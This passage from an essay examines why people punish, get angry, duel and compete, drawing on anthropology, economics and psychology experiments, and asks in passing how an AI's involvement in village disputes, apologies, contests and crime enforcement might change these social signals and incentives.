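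War is an extreme example. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* cites Mathew and Boyd's work among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, whose communities keep warriors cooperating by punishing cowardice and desertion. Critics have suggested that some of this punishment may be self-interested, even though it looks public-spirited. A raider is in more danger when his companion runs away, so he is a victim of the desertion and not just a bystander.

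The Turkana may not be typical. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, the most common kind of warfare in small societies is a surprise raid that men are free to join or leave. In the 2023 survey, only 6.9 percent of documents mentioned war cowardice as an offence, and the usual punishment was damage to the man's reputation.

Efficient punishment of deserters can also prevent a rule from changing for the better. Enga men once had a firm duty to fight for their clan. As guns have made the fighting deadlier, many have refused, and their communities are gradually accepting it. Wiessner gives this as an example of how breaking a rule can lead to a better one. If every refusal had brought a beating, the change might never have begun. Hearings leave more room for such changes, because people can argue about whether a rule still makes sense while they settle a case under it. More than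 half of marriages in the area Wiessner studied now begin without the family's permission or the traditional gifts, and the courts hear these couples' disputes too.

### What makes the offender pay?

In private disputes, the victim usually starts the process. A Mentawai mediator waits for somebody to ask for payment, and if the victim lets the matter drop, nobody else is likely to collect from the wrongdoer.

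But Tom hands over a pig because of what may happen if he doesn't, since a grievance alone gives him no reason to. In one Mentawai story, members of a clan killed a man's pig and told his negotiators that they would not pay, so the man killed two of the clan's members. The Nuer chief could bring a killer's family to the table partly because the victim's family might otherwise take revenge. The part of conflict that does most of the enforcing seems to be the threat of retaliation, which the victim could carry out but usually does not need to.

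The threat does not have to be violent. Tom may pay because he will need Ruth's help next year, or because he will one day need his neighbours to contribute to his own settlement. One Mentawai victim asked for a wok worth about a million rupiah, got a coconut tree worth a tenth of that, and concluded that the other man did not want to be friends.

Threats can also protect a wrongdoer. When a Mentawai man accused his great-uncle of stealing his pig, the great-uncle threatened to break off relations, and the man let the matter go. A threat gives more power to whoever would lose less if it were carried out, even if that person is the thief.

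The settlement keeps the threat from leading to a feud by giving the victim something better than revenge and making clear to the offender when the matter is over. Without a settlement, a threat that works nine times out of ten still leads to a feud the tenth time. But without the threat, the offender could refuse to settle. None of these studies tested whether people would keep paying without the threat, so its importance is inferred from how the disputes unfolded.

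The threat of punishment can come from someone other than the victim. In the 60-society study, Garfield and colleagues found less punishment by victims in societies with more specialised work, money, writing and central government, and somewhat more punishment on behalf of the community. That fits the idea that courts take over punishment from victims, though a comparison of societies can't show that one caused the other. If the idea is right, Ruth could give up her power to retaliate and still get paid, as long as Tom already had reason to fear the court.

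## What do anger, revenge and punishment signal?

When Ada gives up a morning to tell Tom what she thinks of him, the people watching learn something about Ada. If a court deals with Tom instead, Ruth gets her money, but the villagers may learn less about one another. According to several theories, people get angry and punish partly because of what others learn from it. If so, an AI that took over the punishing, or talked people out of it, would also remove information people use to decide whom to trust and whom to leave alone.

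### Punishing as proof of character

Suppose nobody in the village can tell which neighbours are trustworthy, and being trusted is worth 3 to anyone. A trustworthy person loses 1 by punishing a cheat, and an untrustworthy person loses 4. If punishing earns trust, a trustworthy person who punishes gains 2 overall, while an untrustworthy one loses 1. Only trustworthy people will punish, so the villagers can safely trust anyone who does. Punishment is then a costly signal, and it works because untrustworthy people lose more by punishing. If everyone lost only 1, everyone would punish, and the villagers would learn nothing about who was trustworthy.

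Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, give two reasons why trustworthy people might lose less by punishing than others do. Trustworthy people tend to be those who gain from long-term cooperation, so they also gain more when a victim or a leader rewards them for deterring a cheat. They also attract more partners, who can protect them if the cheat retaliates.

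The model is less clear-cut than the example above. How much a person loses by punishing varies from one occasion to the next, and the loss is small more often, but not always, for trustworthy people. Say half the villagers are trustworthy, and a partner gains 1 by dealing with one of them and loses 2 by dealing with anyone else. A partner who chooses at random loses 0.5 on average. If the loss from punishing is small enough that 40 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of the others punish, then four in five punishers are trustworthy, and a partner who chooses a punisher gains 0.4 on average.

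Now suppose people can also help victims, and that helping is easy for 80 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of the others. If how easy it is to help is independent of how easy it is to punish, 8 percent of trustworthy people and 9 percent of the others will punish without helping. Choosing someone who does that loses about 0.6, because failing to help counts against Ada more than punishing counts in her favour.

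Jordan and colleagues tested this with 1,199 pairs of people online. One member of each pair had the chance to pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money, to share money with a stranger, or to do both. The other member saw what the first did and chose how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled that money, and the receiver could return any amount of it.

| | Could only punish | Could do both | Could only help |
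|---|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra sent to punishers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra returned by punishers | 8 | no clear difference | – |
| Share who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra sent to helpers | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra returned by helpers | – | 22 | 25 |

Punishers really were more trustworthy, but when people could also help, observers learned almost nothing from whether someone punished. Fear of punishers doesn't explain why senders gave them more money. In a further experiment, senders who did better by finding a trustworthy partner gave punishers 16 points more than non-punishers, while senders who did better by giving more to people willing to retaliate gave punishers only 3 points more.

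Jordan and colleagues did not vary what punishing cost different people, so their experiments leave part of the model's explanation untested. People also don't need to signal deliberately. In *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019), anonymous participants still reported more outrage at selfishness, and paid more to punish it, when they had no chance to share money themselves. Jordan and Rand think people habitually behave as if others are watching. An AI might therefore reduce people's desire to punish by giving them more ways to help, without trying to calm them down.

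### Would you rather have a helper or a punisher?

*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports 24 studies with 21,296 participants. In most of them, one player takes 50 cents from another, and an onlooker can spend 10 cents either to punish the taker by removing 50 cents or to compensate the victim with 50 cents. Participants thought better of onlookers who compensated than of those who punished. Even participants who would have punished the taker themselves rated compensators as more moral and trustworthy, though by a smaller margin.

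Asked what a very moral onlooker would do, 76 percent of participants said compensate the victim, while 93 percent said a very immoral onlooker would punish the offender. These expectations were partly right, since people who chose compensation scored lower on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate others. Participants still viewed punishers favorably, rating them above the middle of the scale, and they thought as well of an onlooker who punished and fully compensated as of one who only compensated.

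Dhaliwal and colleagues found one exception to the preference for compensators. When asked how much money they would entrust to an onlooker, people who preferred punishing trusted punishers with more. Most of the games were hypothetical, but the preference for compensators also appeared in workplace stories and in people's own memories.

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani used real money. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), observers chose between two people who had each had the chance to help a victim, or between two who had each had the chance to punish. They chose the bigger helper 63 times out of 65, but the bigger punisher only 36 times out of 56. People who spent nothing on helping tended to be untrustworthy, and this was much less true of people who spent nothing on punishing. If Ada declines to punish Tom, her neighbours have little reason to think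 less of her. (About half the observers got at least one question about the rules wrong, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

People seem to know how punishing makes them look. In *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021), Chinese students who could choose either response preferred to punish in secret and compensate in public. Compensating earned a better overall reputation than punishing only when the person could have done either.

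Observers can't see why someone punishes. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) reports a study in which 2,010 people in Britain and the United States played six games designed to separate possible motives. The most common strategy was never to punish. When people did punish, their choices fitted a wish to even out earnings better than a wish to change behaviour. The games were anonymous, so they don't test signalling directly, but the results suggest that observers who assume every punisher is defending the rules will often be wrong.

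Showing emotion may help a punisher earn trust. In *Third-party punishers who express emotions are trusted more*, Kupfer and Tybur (2023) argue that anger or disgust reveals the punisher's motives to observers. In *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity* (Seubert and Böckler, 2025), about 100 participants across two experiments judged everyday stories, such as one about a handball player who pushes a teammate. They preferred mild punishments to severe ones, and punishments like giving the offender the cold shoulder to physical ones. Words alone may be enough to earn trust. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders' interpersonal trust* (2025) found that people trusted someone who spoke against a wrongdoer more than someone who stayed neutral.

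People may also reveal their character by acting without first considering what they stand to lose. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* describes five experiments, with 13,060 planned participants, that tested this idea. People who helped without checking the price earned more trust, as an earlier study had found, but people who punished without checking it did not. The result for helping is still uncertain, because FORRT's replication database entry, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, records a failed 2024 replication of the earlier study.

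Together, these experiments give an AI little reason to preserve punishment as a way for people to show good character. If Ada wants her neighbours to trust her, she would do better to help Ruth save the rest of the crop.

### Anger as a threat and as a demand

Helping Ruth would not show that Ada is dangerous to cheat. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), gives the example of a man with a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it. A thief can safely steal the briefcase if he knows the man is sensible, but will leave it alone if he expects the man to be furious and go to court anyway. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, had argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that self-interest would lead people to abandon.

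Suppose Tom gains 1 by staying at home on harvest day and Ruth loses 3. If she retaliated, she would lose another 2 and he would lose 4. A calm Ruth would not retaliate once the crop had rotted, and Tom knows it. But if he thinks there is more than a one in four chance that she will lose her temper and retaliate, he can expect to lose by staying at home. If he misjudges her one year in ten, she loses 5 in that year, or 0.5 a year on average, compared with 3 every year if she were calm.

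An AI that reliably soothed Ruth would therefore make her easier to exploit, provided Tom knew about it. But a deposit could replace her anger. If Tom leaves a deposit worth more than 1 and loses it by staying at home, he has the same reason to turn up even if Ruth is calm. The deposit also avoids a serious weakness of anger, which is that two people who are both committed to retaliating may be unable to stop.

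Frank's theory requires that other people can see anger and that it is hard to fake. Otherwise, calm people would pretend to be angry. He thought involuntary signs, such as facial expressions, make pretending difficult, though not impossible.

Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides see anger more as a bid for better treatment. In 2009 they reported that, as they had predicted, physically stronger men said they got angry more easily and won more of their conflicts. A deposit would get Tom to the harvest, but Ruth would still have to complain for him to learn what else he does that she resents. She can do so without threatening him if he has other reasons to listen.

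This account may also explain some anger on behalf of others. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) found that people who saw a player mistreat someone else expected worse treatment from that player, and that this expectation predicted how much they punished. When they knew how the player had treated them, that mattered more than how the player had treated others. So Ada may be angry with Tom because she expects him to mistreat her too. If Tom can convince her that he won't, her anger may fade even if Ruth is no better off.

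### Honour, duels and prison fights

In some settings, people use violence to show what they are like. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders need a reputation for violence because a thief can drive off a whole herd in one night. Without effective law, a man who lets an insult pass suggests that he will let a theft pass too. They used this to explain why white men in the American South killed more often in arguments than northerners did, but not more often during other crimes.

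In an experiment they ran with colleagues, a man bumped into some male students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Each student in the study then met a very large man walking toward him down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had been insulted stepped aside at about three feet, compared with about nine feet for those who had not. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside. The samples were small, and critics have questioned whether herding explains the pattern of southern homicide.

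Police who recover stolen cattle are a good substitute here because they make it much less important to know which herders are fierce. However, men can keep fighting after the need has passed if they expect their neighbours to despise them for backing down. Joseph Vandello, Cohen and Sean Ransom reported in 2008 that southern men overestimated how aggressive their peers were. An AI might prevent some fights just by telling people accurately what their neighbours think.

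*The Duel of Honor* (2006), by the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed, argues that European gentlemen fought duels for a different reason, to show that they had invested in the relationships that made a man reliable. High offices depended on patronage, and patrons could not easily see who had made this investment. Suppose a duel carries a 5 percent chance of death and each man values his life at 100, so that fighting means an expected loss of 5 for either. Keeping his place in society is worth 10 to a man who has spent years building those relationships, but only 2 to one who has not. The first man therefore fights, while the second refuses and loses his place.

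The danger had to fall within a certain range. If half of all duellists died, the expected loss from fighting would be 50 and neither man would accept, and if nobody could get hurt, both would. Skill also had to matter little, or the duel would have tested marksmanship. Allen and Reed think this explains the formal rules and the use of inaccurate pistols. On their theory, duelling declined as governments came to rely on professional officials, whom they could examine and supervise. Examinations and audits are a much better guide to a man's work than his willingness to duel. The theory fits many of the odd details of duelling, though changes in law and public opinion happened at the same time and may also have helped end it.

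Prison fights are harder to replace. Diego Gambetta, a sociologist, argued in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) that prisoners fight partly because they lack information about each other. A man with a known record of violence has less need to fight. A newcomer may have to fight, even if he expects to lose, to show that he would resist being robbed. Gambetta pointed out that younger and less experienced prisoners often fight more than hardened ones. Youth alone might explain some of that, but his theory also predicts more fighting when prisons move people around and they have to establish their reputations again.

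A boxing match would show how strong a new prisoner is, but not whether he would resist someone who frightens him. An AI could publish every prisoner's history of violence, which might prevent some fights but would also give bullies a list of easy victims. Better protection would do more good, because a prisoner who cannot be robbed doesn't need to show that he will fight back. Without it, prisoners may find their own substitutes. David Skarbek, in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), argued that as California's prisons grew too large for personal reputations to work, prisoners relied on gangs, which took responsibility for their members' conduct. A gang tattoo carries some of the information that a fight used to, but the wearer is also obliged to fight for the gang.

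### When a signal becomes free

Suppose Tom wants Ruth's trust back, which is worth 3 to him, and has to write her an apology. If he is sorry, a good one takes an evening, an effort of 1. If he isn't, he has to think hard about harm he doesn't care about, an effort of 4, so he won't write one. A good apology is therefore evidence that he is sorry. If an AI drafts it, the effort falls to 0.1 either way, so he will send one whether or not he is sorry. If Ruth thought there was an even chance he was sorry before reading the apology, she should still think so afterwards, though she would learn something if none came.

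People seem to discount words they think a machine supplied. In a 2023 study by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, people saw conversation partners who used AI-suggested replies as more cooperative, but thought worse of partners they suspected of using them. The recipient's beliefs also matter with punishment. In studies by Mott and Solomon (2025), participants predicted how a punishment would change someone's behaviour based on what kind of punishment that person thought it was, even when the person was mistaken.

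A rebuke written by an AI keeps more of its value than an apology written by one, as long as the sender signs it. The AI can save Ada the trouble of writing to Tom, but she still risks that he will stop lending her his cart. If the AI sends rebukes on everyone's behalf without asking, nobody takes that risk, so the rebukes, like the fines from Alam and Rai's paid punishers, no longer show who minds.

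An AI could also hide anger that Tom needs to know about. If it turns Ruth's furious letter into a polite one, he may think she has accepted the loss and stay at home again next year. If every letter in the village is equally polite, or equally indignant, Ruth may have to do something more drastic to show that she is really angry. People could turn to harmful signals when mild ones no longer tell others anything, though nobody seems to have tested this.

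Payments would remain more reliable signals than apologies, because Tom still has to give up a pig even if an AI writes him a perfect apology. The AI could help Tom work out what he owes Ruth, and leave him to take the pig over and apologise in his own words.

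## Does rivalry produce innovation?

Kant thought that people would never develop their talents without antagonism, and good evidence shows that rivals push one another to invent things. But most of that evidence comes from firms and people competing under rules that stop them from hurting each other. Suppose Ruth and Tom both make cheese, and the village gives a prize to whoever brings more good cheeses to market. They have ten each. Tom can get ahead by making an eleventh, or by leaving one of Ruth's in the sun to spoil. Either way he leads by one, but the village ends up with 21 good cheeses in the first case and 19 in the second. Evidence that rivalry leads people to make more cheese doesn't justify letting them spoil each other's.

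### Escaping a rival or losing the reward

Economists have long disagreed about whether even peaceful competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that it can discourage invention. If rivals copy a new product immediately, its price falls to what it costs to make, and the inventor never earns back the cost of the research. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has a weak reason to invent, because a new product would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns.

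*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a firm that is ahead earns 12, the firm behind earns nothing, and each unit a firm stands to gain adds 1 percentage point to its chance of innovating in any year. The leader has no reason to innovate again, because its rival would then copy the leader's old technology and stay one step behind. Tougher competition lowers what the firms earn when they are level.

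| | Soft competition | Moderate competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm earns when level | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Gain from catching up | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Share of time the firms are level | 71% | 33% | 9% |
| Innovations per century | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

Innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. When competition is weak, a firm that falls behind soon catches up, and the two then stay level for years under little pressure. Tougher competition gives them a reason to try to get ahead of each other. But when competition is fierce, one firm quickly pulls ahead, and the other has little reason to catch up because doing so would only lead to a price war.

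Aghion and colleagues looked for an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation among 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. Patents increased as competition grew, peaked where margins were about 5 percent, and then decreased. The typical industry was close to the peak.

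A successful inventor may drive out rivals, so innovation could affect competition as well as the other way round. Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by using changes that governments had made for other reasons, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. They still found the inverted U. They also found it when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result could be due to chance.

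*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews the studies that followed the 2005 paper, which Griffith co-wrote. Researchers found the inverted U in Switzerland, France, the Netherlands and South Africa. One study of American data found that innovation only fell as competition increased, and a Spanish study found that it rose. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", and that on average more competition goes with more innovation. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2024) have since found an inverted U among the companies that spend the most on research worldwide.

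The falling side of the curve is less certain than the rising side. *Is There Really an Inverted U-shaped Relation Between Competition and R&D?* found the fall when it measured competition by industry concentration, but not when it used profit margins, as Aghion and colleagues had. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) showed that the usual statistical test, which fits a parabola to the data, often reports a U shape when the curve only levels off. Aghion and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve, which turned down as well, but Simonsohn warns that such curves can't serve as a test either.

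There is separate evidence that competition reduces the reward for inventing. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) looked at mergers between competitors, which tend to leave the remaining firms in the industry with less competition. Patents granted to those firms just after a merger was announced were worth 2.8 percent more on average, though this doesn't show that the firms went on to invent more.

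Peace between firms can also be bad for everyone else. In a cartel, for example, sellers agree to stop competing, and their customers pay higher prices. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one study in which innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. They cite another in which firms innovated more while in a cartel than after prosecutors ended it. The cartel study suggests that higher profits helped the firms pay for research. If so, grants or loans might fund that research without price-fixing.

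### One good rival is enough

*Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied individual designers instead of firms. Gross collected 122 online logo contests sponsored by small businesses and other organisations. The average contest lasted eight days, offered $250 to a single winner, and attracted 96 designs from 33 people. Sponsors could rate designs from one to five stars while the contest was open. Designers could see how many designs had received each rating, but not the ratings of particular rival designs.

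Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design resembled the same person's earlier ones. Designers who had received five stars mostly submitted small variations on the winning idea. When they knew a rival also had five stars, this tendency fell by about half. Because sponsors gave ratings at unpredictable times, Gross could compare designers who knew about a strong rival with those who did not yet know. Designers' behavior was unrelated to ratings that had not yet arrived.

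Near the end of a contest, top-rated designers were most likely to try something original when their rivals had exactly one five-star design, and 52 percent did so. When rivals had three or more, the chance of a top-rated designer giving up approached 70 percent.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a new design would take Ruth $50 worth of work. Against one equal rival, it might raise her chance of winning the $250 from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth $62.50 to her, so she makes it. Against three equals, it might raise her chance from 25 to 40 percent, which is worth only $37.50, so she stops.

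Original designs seem to have been better than variations. Professional designers whom Gross recruited rated the originals higher on average but disagreed more about them, which fits the idea that originality is risky. The contests were cheap for sponsors partly because at least 32 of the 33 people in a typical contest were paid nothing.

To try harder, these designers mostly needed to know that somebody else was about as good. None of them had to dislike a rival. They could not damage each other's work, and the site banned people who copied.

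### Sabotage and haste

In a laboratory tournament that Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch reported in 2011, players could spend money to raise their own output or lower other players'. A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the losers' led to more effort and more sabotage. Players sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage".

Expecting sabotage can make people work less. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm (2010) paid students to address envelopes by hand and then had them assess each other's work. When the best worker received a bonus, students marked their rivals down and did less work themselves, apparently because they expected their rivals to mark them down too. The bonus increased effort only when students had no say in each other's scores.

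Firms can do something similar. Griffith and Van Reenen describe the European Commission's 2004 case against Microsoft for making it harder for rivals' software to work with its own. Such conduct can discourage both sides from inventing, since a firm that can cripple a competitor's product has less need to improve its own.

Even without sabotage, a race can lower the quality of the work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes standard measures of quality. The economist Matt Clancy explains that scientists also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so researchers can see how many teams are working on the same protein.

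Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to compare proteins that looked more and less promising beforehand. The promising ones attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the difference, though promising proteins might also be harder to study. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor results would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

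In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein studied what scientists lose by coming second in these races. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that came second were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. If the winner gets 100 citations, the runner-up gets 79, or 44 percent of the total. Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who expected coming second to be worse than it is. Telling scientists the real figures might persuade some of them to take more care.

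A race still has advantages. A drug company may prefer a rough protein structure this year to an excellent one in three years, and two teams can check each other's results. The damage comes from rewarding speed much more than quality. A journal could reduce that damage by agreeing to publish both teams' papers if the teams finish within a few months of each other.

### People who lose when others invent

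Ruth may harm Tom just by inventing something useful. Suppose she builds a press that makes cheese at half the cost. She gains 10 a year, her customers gain 6, and Tom loses 8 because he can't match her prices. Economists call it creative destruction when a better product creates wealth and destroys the business of whoever sold the old one. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of it in 1992.

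In 2025 they shared half of the Nobel prize in economics for that work. The other half went to the historian Joel Mokyr, who studied why growth became continuous only in the last two centuries. He argued that people needed to know why their inventions worked, so that they could build on them, and that society had to be open to new ideas. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize announcement, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), adds that creative destruction causes conflicts, and that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless somebody manages them constructively.

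Tom, for instance, might persuade the village to ban the press. An AI that prevented every loss would side with him and leave the village 8 a year poorer than it would be with the press, but giving his loss no weight would be unfair to him. A better solution is to let Ruth use the press and pay Tom 8 out of the 16 that she and her customers gain. Real governments rarely compensate people so precisely, but unemployment pay and retraining can make losing a job less frightening and so weaken opposition to change.

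The village arithmetic leaves out what other people learn from Ruth's press. Inventors who think only of profit ignore both their rivals' losses and the knowledge that others gain from their inventions. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most studies find this knowledge to be worth more than the losses, which means that firms do less research than would be best for society. This is a reason for an AI to be cautious about protecting Tom's business, but not about helping Tom himself.

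### Disagreement inside a group

People on the same side can also challenge each other. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested a common rule of brainstorming, that nobody should criticise anyone else's ideas. They gave 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion. Each group had five people, one of whom only took notes. Some groups got no further instructions, others were told not to criticise, and the rest were told to debate and even criticise each other's ideas.

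| | No further instructions | "Do not criticise" | "Debate and criticise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| Total ideas per person | 5.79 | 6.85 | 7.44 |

Groups told to debate and criticise produced the most ideas per person, including ideas that people wrote down afterwards. During the discussion itself, they also produced more ideas than groups with no further instructions, but their lead over groups told not to criticise could be due to chance. The study did not measure the quality of the ideas or report how much people actually criticised each other. Permission to criticise may have helped by making criticism seem like a contribution to the group rather than an insult.

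Nemeth has also studied whether a group can get the benefits of disagreement by asking someone to pretend to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured a low award in a compensation case and learned that two others agreed. Sometimes another person argued for a high award, and participants thought this person either believed it or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The experimenters wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both cases. Real dissent led participants to consider the case from more sides, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for their original view.

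*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) looked at the solutions people produced as well as their thoughts. Real dissent again worked better, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view they argued. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is only playing a part. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to think for themselves. An AI that agrees too readily would give a group none of these benefits.

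These experiments involved strangers who didn't have to keep working together afterwards. In real teams, an argument about a plan can become personal. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled earlier studies in 2003 and found that teams with more conflict, whether about the task or personal, performed worse, with correlations of about −0.2. Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn did the same in 2012 with 116 studies of 8,880 groups. Personal conflict was still associated with worse performance, but disagreement about the task had almost no overall relation to it. Task disagreement seemed more useful in top management teams, and where it was less strongly associated with personal conflict.

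Such correlations can't establish what caused what, since failing teams have more to argue about. They also mostly concern general performance. A 2009 review of research on innovation by Ute Hülsheger, Neil Anderson and Jesús Salgado found that it had little relation to either kind of conflict, and that teams whose members felt attached to each other tended to be somewhat more innovative. The evidence therefore gives some support for letting people object, but none for making them dislike each other.

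### Does war make people inventive?

The Second World War brought rapid progress in radar, computing, jet aircraft and nuclear power. Daniel Gross, who ran the logo study, and Bhaven Sampat found that American regions whose laboratories received more wartime research contracts produced more patents for decades afterward.

But the fighting did not make the research possible. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and wartime governments later paid to work out how to mass-produce it, partly by getting competing companies to share what they learned. The American agency that awarded the research contracts spent roughly half a billion dollars and the atomic bomb project cost about two billion, together less than 1 percent of the around 300 billion that the war cost the United States. Much of the rest went on things that armies used up or destroyed. The economic historian Alexander Field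 has argued that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, as factories switched to unfamiliar products amid shortages.

Defenders of the link between war and invention can fairly reply that nobody would have voted for even that 1 percent in peacetime, since a frightened public may pay for research it would otherwise refuse. But that fear doesn't require a war. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union there, and governments spent heavily on vaccines in 2020 because of a virus. The Second World War also killed tens of millions of people, and nobody can know what they would have invented.

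### What hostility adds

The useful kinds of rivalry gave people something to gain or lose. Gross's designers recycled old ideas when nobody was close behind them, and firms in the model rarely innovated when they shared a market comfortably. Useful rivalry also kept people independent, unlike cartel members, who no longer try to win customers from each other, or a devil's advocate, who isn't defending their own view. It also let newcomers and minorities challenge whoever was ahead, even when that was unwelcome.

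Hostility may still add some effort. Gavin Kilduff found in 2014 that members of a running club ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a personal rival was in the race. But these rivals were mostly people of similar ability who had often raced each other closely, so they may not have disliked each other. The result may also not apply to innovation, because running faster is different from having a new idea, and runners have few ways to slow a rival down. Kilduff and his colleagues later found that people are more willing to behave unethically against a rival than against an ordinary competitor.

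Ruth may well make better cheese because she can't stand losing to Tom. She might do the same if he were a friend whose cheese was as good as hers, and then she would have less reason to tamper with his milk. An AI that helped run the village prize could tell them both how close the contest was and lock up the cheeses at night to prevent sabotage.

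## Is the best amount of crime zero?

Locking up the village's cheeses would stop Ruth and Tom from spoiling each other's, but if the lock costs more than the cheeses it saves, the village is better off with a little sabotage. Economists reason about crime in general the same way. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asks "how many offenses should be permitted", and the answer is usually more than none. But the argument depends heavily on the cost of enforcement, which AI may greatly reduce.

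### When preventing a crime costs more than the crime

Becker adds up everything that society loses through one kind of crime:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

- L is the total loss, and O is the number of offences.
- D(O) is the harm the offences do to other people, minus what the offenders gain.
- p is the share of offences that end in a conviction.
- C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting offenders.
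- f is what a punishment costs the offender, in money or its equivalent.
- b turns that into a cost to society. It is about 0 for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and more than 1 for prison, because taxpayers also have to pay for guards and buildings.

People commit fewer offences when conviction is more likely or punishment is harsher, so a government can always reduce the net harm from crime by spending more on police or increasing penalties. Becker advises doing so only until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it prevents.

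Suppose a town has 100 thefts a year, each doing 1,000 of harm. The thieves pay fines, so the last term is zero, and we ignore what they gain. The town can pay for up to three extra patrols. The first prevents 30 thefts, the second 15 and the third 8.

| Patrols | Thefts left | Total loss at 10,000 a patrol | Total loss at 1,000 a patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 80,000 | 71,000 |
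| 2 | 55 | 75,000 | 57,000 |
| 3 | 47 | 77,000 | 50,000 |

If each patrol costs 10,000, the town should stop after two and accept 55 thefts, because a third would prevent only 8,000 of harm. If AI monitoring does the same work for 1,000, the third is well worth having. Since each theft does 1,000 of harm, any further step that prevents more than one theft is also worth taking. If the next three steps prevented 4, 2 and 1 thefts, the town would gain from the first two and break even on the last. About 40 thefts would remain, but only because more monitoring would no longer prevent any. Becker accepts that if enforcement cost nothing and every offence did more harm than good, the best number of offences would be zero.

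Traffic law is already moving toward more enforcement. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) use it to show how automated and private enforcement could greatly increase total enforcement. Streetsblog's *Automated Enforcement* page reported in 2026 that a camera scheme in Philadelphia had reduced double parking within a year.

But punishment is still expensive when detection is cheap. Suppose 41 thefts a year remain and jailing each thief costs society 5,000. If the town catches one thief in ten, jail costs 20,500 a year. If cameras raise that to nine in ten and the thefts continue, jail costs 184,500, far more than the thefts themselves. The town could instead cut sentences to a ninth, and thieves would still face the same punishment on average. Legislators often set penalties assuming that most offenders will escape, and those penalties become much too harsh once few do.

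### Certain or severe?

Whether the town can safely shorten its sentences depends on what deters people. If thieves cared only about the average punishment, p × f, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few severely. Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended toward this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But juries may refuse to convict when punishments are so severe. Stigler, another economist, pointed out that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

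Thieves also seem to care more about being caught than about the sentence. Becker cites studies from the 1960s in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the length of the prison term did, and infers that offenders like taking risks. They may also think little about the distant future, or not know what the sentence is. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the later evidence in 2013 and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people far more than longer sentences do, especially where sentences are already long.

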